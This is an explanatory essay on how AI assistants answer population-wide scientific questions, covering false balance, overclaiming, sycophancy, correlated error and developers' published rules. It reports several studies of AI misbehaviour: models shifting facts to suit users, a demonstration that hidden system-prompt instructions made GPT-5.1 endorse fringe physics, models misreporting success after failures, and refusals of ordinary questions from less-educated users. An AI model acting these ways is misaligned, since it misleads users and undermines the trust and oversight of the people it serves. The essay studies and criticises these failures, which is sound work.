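# How AI assistants should answer scientific questions that affect a whole population

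## What counts as a population-wide question, and how an answer can fail

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary conversation. Each runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. People use assistants to draft letters and fix spreadsheets, but also to ask scientific questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, whether human activity is warming the planet, or whether fluoride in tap water is harmful. These questions raise a problem that the other tasks do not, because the answers matter to many people besides the person asking. Work on this problem comes from science communication (the study of how the public learns what researchers find), tests of language models, and an old philosophical dispute about where science ends and politics begins.

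There are good recent figures on how many people use chatbots for health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that 34% of US adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, based on a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026. Pew's detailed results (2026) show that 51% used chatbots for anything at all, so roughly two in three chatbot users bring health questions to them. Other polls gave similar results, allowing for their shorter time windows. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gave 32% for the past year, and a Gallup poll described in AP's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) gave about a quarter for the past 30 days. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports more than 300 million people a week worldwide, but this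 is the company's own count, published in a product announcement that doesn't explain the method.

Most of these questions are personal. Pew's respondents wanted to know what was causing a symptom (25%) or what their lab results meant (20%), and none of the eight reasons is specific to questions like vaccine safety. So the figures show that very many people consult assistants about health, but not how often they ask population-wide questions.

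### Three examples and some terms

A population-wide question is one whose answer bears on the health, safety or shared decisions of a whole population. "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?" is a population-wide question, unlike "Why does my knee hurt?", because even if the parent asking has only one child in mind, the same evidence answers it for every other parent.

Some of these questions have settled answers. Human activity is the main cause of the warming since 1950, and an assistant asked about the cause should say so plainly. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) uses climate change as its main test case for language models because the scientific agreement on it is so explicit and well documented.

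Other questions are open, such as whether eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease. Large studies that followed people for years have found different results, partly because people who eat many eggs also differ from others in the rest of their diet and habits. A good answer includes both the disagreement and how big the risk could plausibly be.

A third sort mixes findings with values. Should a state require the measles vaccine before a child can start school? Research can estimate how well the vaccine works, how often it causes serious side effects and how far a requirement raises the number of vaccinated children. Whether the state may override a parent's refusal is a value judgement, a claim about what matters or what ought to be done, and no amount of evidence settles it alone. (Cheon put value-laden items in a separate set and kept them out of the main results.)

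The warming question is settled because nearly all researchers competent on it agree, and they have come to agree through published evidence and criticism. This expert consensus is different from an official position, which is what a government agency or an international body states. The two usually match, so an assistant can often rely on the official position to identify the consensus. But an agency can lag behind the research, or change its statement when the government changes, and an assistant that relies on it will then misstate the consensus.

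Calibration is the match between how sure a source sounds and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes a hundred claims at 80% confidence, about eighty of them prove true. A source that is always certain but right only 80% of the time is overconfident. One that says "perhaps" about claims that always prove true is underconfident, which is also poor calibration, though people tend to excuse it as modesty.

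Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the reliability of the source, which is harder to achieve with assistants than it may seem. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that citizens take fluent language as a sign of technical expertise because they have few other signs to go on, and a language model is fluent whether or not it is right. There is some evidence for this worry. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had people with relevant education rate answers to 300 climate questions on presentation (style, clarity, correct language, tone) and substance (accuracy, specificity, completeness, and how well the answer conveyed uncertainty). With a basic prompt, GPT-4 averaged 4.34 for clarity and 2.73 for uncertainty. The models tested date from 2023 and are now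 several generations old, and the answers were only three or four sentences long, which left little room for caveats. Still, readers cannot see this gap, because they can tell that an answer is clear but not that it leaves out uncertainty.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The first failure is to treat settled science as an open debate. This usually takes the form of false balance, which means presenting a well-supported finding and its fringe rejection as if they had comparable support. Suppose someone asks whether human activity is warming the planet, and the assistant replies that scientists hold differing views, then gives each view a paragraph. Every sentence in the reply might be accurate, since dissenters do exist, but the reader still gets the wrong idea of how much evidence and how many experts support each view. As Cheon notes, researchers in science communication have long warned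 that false balance weakens the public's perception of consensus.

Recognizing false balance requires knowing the state of the evidence, though, because a falsely balanced answer can have the same layout as a fair one. The same two paragraphs would be a fair reply to the question about eggs.

The opposite failure, usually called *overclaiming*, is to claim more than the evidence supports. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) defines it as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim. Scope is the least obvious of these and probably the easiest to get wrong. For example, if a trial finds that a drug helped most of the patients who took it, the summary "the drug is effective" omits both the proportion of patients it helped and the restriction to the people in the trial.

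In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models had written of abstracts and articles from leading journals, and checked whether the summaries turned a quantified result into an unquantified one, a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or a description into a recommendation. They also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by human experts, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The share of texts with a broad conclusion was 45 percentage points higher in ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical abstracts than in the abstracts themselves, and 60 points higher when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the Claude models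 they tested did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect, so overgeneralising is not a fixed property of language models.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and developers have replaced them since. They also judged each summary against the wording of the original text, so a summary could count as too broad and still be true, as they acknowledge. A change of tense alone was enough for a summary to count as too broad. But a later comparison, *Generics in science communication* (2026), points the same way. In it, language models consistently rated broad, unquantified scientific statements higher than laypeople did.

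An answer can also overclaim by moving from description to recommendation. "Patients with this disorder benefit from this therapy" is a finding, but "Doctors should recommend this therapy" needs further premises about costs, alternatives and what patients want. On a population-wide question, the step is larger and easier to miss. An answer that goes from "the vaccine prevents measles" to "the science says schools must require it" presents a policy preference as a scientific finding.

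If people learn that an assistant presented a guess as a fact in the name of "the science", we might expect them to trust experts less, since they have a reason to doubt the next claim made in that name, even a sound one. This is an argument about how sensible readers would respond, and experiments would be needed to show how actual readers do. It still makes overclaiming risky, even in a good cause, for an assistant that wants people to believe true things about vaccines.

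On factual questions, both failures are failures of calibration, and an instruction meant to correct one can cause the other. An assistant told to "always present both sides" will sound too uncertain about warming, while one told to "always state the science firmly" will sound too certain about eggs. Calibration applies only partly to the mandate question, because value judgements can't be scored by how often they prove true.

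### How an assistant arrives at an answer

What an assistant writes depends on the text it learned from, further training towards answers that people prefer, standing instructions from the developer and, in many products, a web search. Each can make either failure more likely.

A language model first learns by predicting huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Collins and colleagues observe that mainstream science dominates online writing on technical subjects, so models mostly reproduce mainstream answers. They do worse on subjects with less writing. Collins and colleagues asked a set of models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses. No neutron star can be much heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models detected the error. An assistant asked about a new outbreak or a newly suspected food additive might similarly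 have few good texts to draw on and still give a fluent answer.

The developer then trains the model on preferences. People compare answers and mark the better one, or the developer writes down principles for good answers, and the training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. This training turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it is also a plausible source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what users seem to want to hear. People like agreement, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts to have models carry out research by themselves, describes a related habit in which the models kept reporting success after clear failures. The paper attributes this habit to the same training, but states that as a belief and did not test it.

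Sycophancy could produce both failures, giving doubters false balance and enthusiasts overclaiming. How far this happens with settled science is less clear. Cheon asked three small, freely downloadable models about climate, vaccines and evolution, varying how sceptical the user sounded, and found no general shift towards false balance. When the user was strongly sceptical, one model, Llama, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths grew weaker. These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, and Cheon relied mainly on counts of certain kinds of wording, so the result is best read as a reason not to assume that sycophancy always shifts answers in the same direction.

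**Standing instructions.** The developer, or a company building on the developer's model, can give the assistant a system prompt, which is a text that it reads before every conversation and that the user normally doesn't see. Instructions can improve an answer. When Bulian and colleagues described their criteria in the prompt, GPT-4's score for uncertainty rose from 2.73 to 2.92, though clarity fell slightly. Instructions can also do a lot of harm. Without changing the model, Collins and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, an online archive of physics outside the mainstream. They told it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to the archive.

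Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether a closed mathematical formula gives the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. No such formula is known. The ordinary model scored 7 and 8. The altered one answered yes, in several ways, and scored 0 and 0. Choosing the papers took about ten hours. Collins and colleagues call this a demonstration, which is fair. It shows that someone who wants to alter a model this way can do so with little effort and without the user seeing it, but not whether anyone running a widely used assistant has done so.

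**Web search.** Many assistants now search the web before they answer. Karandeep Singh, chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told AP that users get an "executive summary" instead of ten or thirty links. Search lets an assistant use evidence published after its training ended, which matters when research is still changing. But the answer depends on which pages come up and how much of them the assistant can read. Scientists learn what they can safely ignore from years among their peers, and Collins and colleagues point out that language models lack this experience.

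Even good sources can mislead if the assistant sees only part of them. Journals often put the full article behind a paywall and leave the abstract free. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model judge how strongly papers stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. An assistant that reads only abstracts would therefore see the stronger version and could repeat it faithfully, even without sycophancy or a hostile instruction. Thelwall examined papers, not the answers assistants write from them, so the size of the effect on readers is still unknown.

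## How answering millions of people differs from advising one

A doctor who repeats an overconfident claim from an abstract passes it on to her own patients, while an assistant that does so passes it on to nearly everyone who asks. The assistant's wording varies between conversations because a language model picks its words partly at random, but every answer comes from the same training, so the same mistakes tend to recur.

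### The answer as a policy

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a description of how its Claude models should behave. It treats Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send the same message. Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending a message and ask which response would be best overall.

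Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Of 1,000 people who ask this, a few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the reply.

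The exercise was designed with misuse in mind, but it also applies to population-wide questions. If 1,000 people ask whether the measles vaccine is safe, many might be parents with an appointment coming up, some might be students, some might have already decided against it, and a few might have a child with a severely weakened immune system. The assistant usually can't tell which of them is asking. "Yes, it's safe for everyone" works for most of them but is wrong for the few whose child has a severe immune deficiency, because the vaccine contains a live, weakened virus and doctors don't give it to people with that condition. Adding a sentence about this exception makes the answer correct for everyone who asks.

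Sometimes the number of people asking changes which answer is correct. Suppose a parent in a town where almost every child has had the measles vaccine asks how likely her own unvaccinated child is to catch measles. "Very unlikely" is true, and a friend could safely say it. But if an assistant tells every parent in town the same thing, and enough of them skip the vaccine because of it, measles comes back and the answer becomes false. A better answer is that the risk is low while nearly all the other children are vaccinated, and rises as more families skip the vaccine. This is also more useful to the parent who asked, since she presumably wants to know what her child's safety depends on.

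Anthropic also claims that Claude nudging people towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. The document offers no data for this, but an answer read by ten million people would change 100,000 minds even if it persuaded only 1% of them.

### The arithmetic of shared error

Suppose ten million people ask a yes-or-no question, and any adviser they consult has a 5% chance of being wrong about it.

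Suppose 10,000 independent advisers serve 1,000 people each, and each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong. The number of wrong advisers follows a binomial distribution, with a mean of 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. Each wrong adviser misleads 1,000 people, so about 500,000 people are misled, with a standard deviation of about 22,000. The total will almost certainly fall between 430,000 and 570,000.

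If one assistant instead answers all ten million people, the expected number misled is still 500,000, but there is a 95% chance that the assistant misleads nobody and a 5% chance that it misleads everyone. The standard deviation is about 2.2 million, a hundred times larger.

Suppose a single assistant and many independent advisers are each wrong 5% of the time. Over a hundred questions, the assistant would mislead everyone on about five, while the advisers would mislead about one person in twenty on each question. The average number of people misled is the same, but the assistant's errors can do more harm because some harms grow faster than the number of people misled. A town can usually contain measles if one parent in twenty wrongly refuses the vaccine, but not if they all do.

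Independent advisers also expose one another's errors by disagreeing. If each is wrong 5% of the time, someone who gets a wrong answer has a 95% chance of hearing a different one from the next adviser, and someone who follows the majority of three will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. Asking the same assistant three times leaves the risk at 5%, at least when the error comes from its training rather than from chance. Contradictions between advisers also alert journalists and researchers to possible errors, and a single assistant that is consistently wrong produces no such contradictions.

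Real advisers are less independent than this, though. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation in the first case rises from 22,000 people to about 690,000. So human expertise already has much of this problem, and the comparison with 10,000 independent advisers understates it.

People can also choose among several assistants, but these may not be independent of each other either. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether automated decision systems that share components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably made these overlapping failures more common, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The result is only suggestive for assistants, because the systems studied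 make decisions about people rather than answer questions. Still, developers train their assistants on overlapping parts of the internet, so asking a second one is probably worth less than asking a second expert who has looked at the evidence separately.

A single assistant also has advantages. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, the expected number of misled people falls to 100,000, though there is a 1% chance that it misleads everyone. Once someone notices an error, a developer can correct it for all users in one update, which nobody can do for 500 mistaken doctors.

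### What may vary and what may not

An assistant can adapt the language, amount of detail, examples and order of its answer to the person asking, but everyone should come away with the same finding and the same idea of how certain it is. For example, a ten-year-old and an epidemiologist may both ask whether vaccines cause autism. The child needs to hear that scientists compared very large numbers of children and found that vaccines don't cause it. The epidemiologist may want the study designs and confidence intervals.

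Facts about the asker should change the answer when they change what is true for that person. A child's immune deficiency should therefore change the answer, but a parent's voting record shouldn't. One way to check is to imagine two askers comparing their answers. The answers can differ in length, but if they disagree about what is true or how sure scientists are, the assistant has served at least one of the askers badly.

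### Do assistants change the facts to suit the asker?

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) is the best recent test, a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations and six systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view over several turns of ordinary chat, then asked the test question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On climate change, the users' views ranged over five levels, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting of the evidence, with 50 conversations per level for each system. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 meant agreement with the consensus that warming is human-caused and serious. As a further check, Timoneda repeated the test on vaccine safety, with only one of the two models scoring the answers.

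| System | Climate score, strongly sceptical user | Climate score, strongly accepting user | Vaccine safety: change in score per step towards acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.24 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.97 | 10.00 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.47 | 10.00 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.78 | 8.35 | 0.70 |

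Four of the six assistants gave sceptics and non-sceptics practically the same answer about the climate. All six moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so these four were able to adapt their answers.

Grok and Gemma failed in different ways. Most of Grok's answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause the warming but played down how serious it is, and between a fifth and a third took the sceptic's side outright. Gemma mostly kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it took one in only 52% to 58% of its answers to sceptics, compared with 96% or more for everyone else. So Gemma was least likely to take a position with the people most likely to be wrong about the climate. An average over only the answers that took a position would largely hide this.

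Sycophancy can't fully explain Grok's scores. Its answers to users who strongly accepted the evidence averaged 8.35, while its first answers to users who had revealed nothing averaged 9.64. A system that only mirrored its users would have scored higher with the first group. The vaccine results are a little worse overall than the climate results. The two extreme users are four steps apart, so DeepSeek's slope of 0.24 adds up to about one point and Grok's to nearly three.

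The study has limits. The users followed scripts in English, and two of the six models tested also did the scoring, although they agreed on 93.9% of classifications and Timoneda got the same main results from each alone. The results are also specific to the releases tested. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated users on both sides in February 2026, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives in July.

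Abortion is a value question, and models change their answers more on those. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious political topics, swapping one side's vocabulary for the other's without changing the question. The swap reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones.

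People also reveal things about themselves without stating an opinion. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and ended each with the same yes-or-no question, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and intense. They measured how likely two downloadable models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were to answer "yes". On politically charged factual questions, both models gave more liberal answers to women than to men and more conservative answers to older people than to younger ones.

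The title overstates the effect. For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts on these questions were around 0.1 or less in log odds, and a shift of 0.1 moves a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. But the question was identical every time, so there was no good reason for any systematic shift, and even a small one affects many people when millions use the assistant.

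Education has produced much larger differences, at least in older models. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions, including 1,000 from science exams. Claude Opus answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8% when the biography described a highly educated Iranian, and 69.3% when it described an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4 stayed above 95% for both of these users.

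Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Across both sets of questions, it declined to answer less-educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given. It refused to tell one of them on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, a question it answered for others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that the biographies were close to caricature, and developers have since replaced these models, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how current assistants behave.

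There is less evidence on how the language of a question affects the answer. Timoneda cites a 2025 study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. *BLEnD* (2024) found that the language of a question affects how well models answer about everyday life in different countries. These findings are a reason to test whether a question about vaccines gets the same answer in Hausa as in English, but they don't show what the result would be, because neither concerns settled science.

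### Whom the assistant serves

Someone could accept all of this and still find the policy view presumptuous. The person asking is an individual who wants help, and nobody appointed the assistant to advise the whole population. We expect a doctor to advise the patient in front of her, and we'd be alarmed if she chose her words for their effect on national statistics. An assistant with the whole population in mind might do that. For example, it might leave out a rare side effect of a vaccine because telling ten million people about it would lower the number who get vaccinated.

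OpenAI has a related worry about its own models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), a post about the company's published rules for model behaviour, states that OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The post explains that OpenAI values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society.

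An answer that reaches ten million people works as a policy, whether or not anyone appointed the assistant to give it. The lack of an appointment is still a good argument against steering people. Someone who writes a popular textbook is in a similar position. Nobody elected her, and having many readers doesn't entitle her to mislead them for their own good, but it does give her a reason to check her facts more carefully than she would in a private letter.

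Hiding the side effect would also be a bad policy. Among ten million people, some will read about it in the leaflet and a few will experience it, and they will reasonably wonder what else the assistant left out. Anthropic similarly warns that because Claude talks with so many people, dishonesty that seems justified in one conversation can severely damage trust later. On a factual question, the individual and the population mostly need the same answer, which here is the truth about the side effect, including how rare it is.

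OpenAI's rules lead to much the same result in a different way. They make truthfulness and objectivity defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so a model shouldn't change the facts it gives just because a user sounds sceptical.

Developers still disagree about who should think about the population, and when. Anthropic wants Claude to imagine the 1,000 users itself, during the conversation. OpenAI leaves more of this to the people who write the rules. Outsiders can criticise written rules in advance, while a model that reasons case by case can handle questions the rule-writers didn't foresee. Both approaches lead to the same answer about the cause of global warming, but they could lead to different emphasis, such as whether an answer about vaccines starts with the benefit to the child or the benefit to the neighbours. No finding settles which should come first, and the complaint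 that nobody appointed the assistant still largely applies to that choice.

### One answer for everyone, or one for each

If everyone gets the same answer, people may come to think alike. Anthropic says Claude should help to avoid "a homogenization of views". Research on hiring gives a theoretical reason to worry about this. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that when employers all rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate in each individual case. A good candidate whom the algorithm underrates can't get a different assessment from another employer.

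Something similar could happen to ideas. If every student, journalist and funder asks the same assistant about an unfashionable hypothesis, and it tells them all that the hypothesis isn't worth their time, nobody may find out if it is right. The comparison is limited, though, because employers are looking for many different good candidates, while the question of what has warmed the planet since 1950 has one answer. If the assistant gives the correct answer, people lose nothing by all hearing it.

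Tailored answers carry the opposite risk. Two neighbours who disagree about a carbon tax can still argue productively if they agree on what is causing the warming. If an assistant tells only one of them that the warming is mostly natural, they are no longer arguing about the same problem. They may not find out why, because each sees only their own conversation. Timoneda points out that differences in how a system treats its users exist only across conversations, so they escape scrutiny more easily.

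Tailoring answers to what each person believes does not restore the protection that independent advisers give, even though different people hear different things. An independent adviser's mistakes do not depend on what the client already believes, so a misled client can easily find someone who disagrees. Tailored mistakes mostly reach people who already hold the mistaken belief, so a climate sceptic who asks again, or compares notes with a like-minded friend, hears the same mistake twice and takes it as confirmation.

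Useful variety has to come from elsewhere, such as human experts or assistants built separately from different data. This needn't reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research showing that, for many prediction tasks, there are many equally accurate models whose predictions differ in individual cases. If the same is true of assistants, people who consult several of them could have a chance of catching errors without giving up accuracy.

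For settled findings, giving different people different facts seems more dangerous than giving everyone the same answer. Timoneda measured this splitting in two of six current systems, whereas the case that uniformity does harm rests on theory and on other kinds of software. Uniformity is more dangerous when the question is open or depends on values, because a single verdict would close a debate that people ought to have. But an assistant can give everyone the same information without giving a verdict. It can describe the same conflicting studies on eggs, or the same arguments for and against requiring the measles vaccine in schools, and let people reach different conclusions. It can also show the evidence behind its settled answers, because a few of ten million readers will know the subject well enough to notice when that evidence doesn't support the claim.

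## What developers and governments require of assistants

A developer's written rules partly determine whether its assistant states a finding flatly or presents several views. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published their rules, and since July 2025 the US government has set conditions for the assistants that federal agencies buy. Most of these rules address political bias, not science, so it isn't obvious what they require when a finding is scientifically settled but politically disputed.

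### Anthropic's rules on honesty

Under the calibration rule in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude's confidence should follow the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". An official position is therefore usually strong evidence about the answer, but it doesn't settle the matter. If an agency deleted its page on the causes of warming, Claude's answer should stay the same, because the temperature records would not have changed.

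The rule requires Claude to judge for itself when the evidence outweighs the official body's position. If Claude overrates its own judgement, it will sometimes contradict an agency that is right, and repeat the mistake to nearly everyone who asks. Anthropic also tells Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, which carries the same risk. On a settled question such reasons should be very rare, since Claude would need to have noticed something that nearly every researcher in the field had missed.

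Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate people, and calls them "epistemic cowardice." Claude may keep its opinions private, such as what it thinks of a carbon tax, but it shouldn't tell a user that the causes of warming are "complicated" just to avoid an argument.

A related rule forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The rule seems to cover false balance even when every sentence in the answer is accurate.

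In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), a post on how Claude should handle politics, Anthropic says it wants Claude to present several perspectives only on questions that lack "empirical or moral consensus". The cause of global warming is an empirical question on which researchers agree, so Claude has no duty to offer a second view. It can still mention that some people reject the finding, and it should explain their arguments if the user asks, without giving a false impression of how strong they are.

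Anthropic doesn't specify whose consensus counts, which leaves some room for error. If a model took "empirical consensus" to mean public agreement, it would treat the main cause of global warming as an open question, because a sizeable minority of Americans doubt that it's human activity. The calibration rule is a reason to reject that reading, because opinion polls aren't evidence about the climate.

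Guidance to present several perspectives when empirical or moral consensus is lacking could also be misapplied when only the moral question is disputed. A carbon tax raises both a settled empirical question (what is warming the planet) and a moral one (who should pay to stop it). Disagreement about the second is enough to call for several perspectives, and Claude should then present different values while keeping the findings fixed. A model might instead include the findings in one side's case and omit them from the other's, which would lead the reader to think the science was also in dispute.

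### Can Anthropic's test tell fairness from false balance?

The same post reports a test of six models from 2025. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair asking for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. The tasks ranged from persuasive essays to evaluations of evidence to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three measures:

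- Even-handedness is whether both answers in a pair show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives is whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals are cases where the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic treats these four results as similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

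Anthropic graded competitors' models with its own model, which could have favoured Anthropic, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. That makes such favouritism less likely. However, GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt while the other models had theirs, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. The test also covered mainly US politics, with one answer to one short prompt at a time.

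A bigger difficulty arises when the evidence on a population-wide question is lopsided. Suppose one prompt asks for research supporting the view that humans are warming the planet, and its partner asks for research supporting the view that the warming is natural. An honest model can draw on a huge literature for the first answer and very little for the second. Because the grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong, the honest model will probably lose marks, and a model that pads out the second answer will probably gain them. The measure of opposing perspectives has the same problem, because it counts whether an answer acknowledges the other side, regardless of whether the evidence supports that side.

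Equal treatment makes sense for pairs about policies, but even a few pairs about settled findings can affect how models compare, because the score is a plain average over pairs. If one pair in twenty set a settled finding against its rejection, a model that was fair about every policy and accurate about every finding could score as low as 95%, while one that was fair about policies but falsely balanced about findings could score 100%. So the test can detect a model that writes a full essay for one party and bullet points for the other, but a gap of a few points among the leaders doesn't show which of them handles settled science better. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate aim, and this test doesn't measure it.

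### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who can change them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the levels since September 2025 have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, from strongest to weakest. Nobody can override a root rule. A user can switch off a user-level rule by explicit request, and hints from the context are enough to override a guideline.

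The two user-level rules that matter most here are "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version removed most of the detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer requirements. Users and developers can still openly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear, which is in effect a rule against sycophancy.

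Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* reproduces an example of this rule. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good answer explains what the decision does, then gives the views of supporters and critics. The bad answer opens with a complaint that the conservative majority has made it much harder for agencies to do their jobs.

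The example is sensible, but it doesn't help much with science. People judge a court ruling partly by their values, so the reader needs both views. If a committed Republican asks what is causing global warming, the rule requires the same answer anyone else would get, and that answer shouldn't be a list of what supporters and critics say. A model that learned only the layout of the good answer could give such a list anyway. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

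OpenAI's Model Spec has changed how it treats settled science. The first version, from May 2024, included an example in which a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to state the scientific consensus and, if the user persisted, to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that version, objected to its tendency to present both sides and asked OpenAI to keep facts apart from values. The 2025 version was clearer and required the model to state well-supported scientific conclusions without ambiguity. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions like "Since the warming is natural, why do we have emissions targets?", where answering as asked can create false balance.

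The Spec's rule that "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" is harder to apply. OpenAI uses it to illustrate how the result depends on which model interprets the rule, in a study that compared people's rankings of answers with the rankings a model produced by applying the Spec. For climate, it is unclear whether "humans aren't causing the warming" is a point on an opinion spectrum or a mistake. If it is a point on the spectrum, a model should write an essay defending the claim when someone asks for one, but if it is a mistake, the model might refuse or add a correction.

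Some further commitments concern influences the user can't see. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), personalisation and localisation must not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. A stored memory of someone's politics therefore shouldn't alter what the assistant tells them about the climate. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Collins and colleagues showed how easily hidden instructions can compromise it. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own product, and the company encourages outside developers to follow such principles without requiring it.

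These requirements don't guarantee that models will follow them. When OpenAI released the October 2026 version of its guidelines, it admitted that its current models don't yet fully reflect them, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. An earlier study, *SpecEval* (2025), used 2,360 prompts to check 16 models against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with language models as judges. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% compliance. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, while GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the tests OpenAI has since built to check its models' compliance.

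### OpenAI's evaluation of political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI also published a test for political bias. The test has about 500 questions covering 100 topics, each phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: voicing personal political opinions, amplifying the user's emotional language, covering a contested topic from one side, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

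The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticises the company for never defining what it means by bias. It argues that OpenAI talks about objectivity and truth-seeking but measures a handful of behaviours, most of which concern how the model conducts itself.

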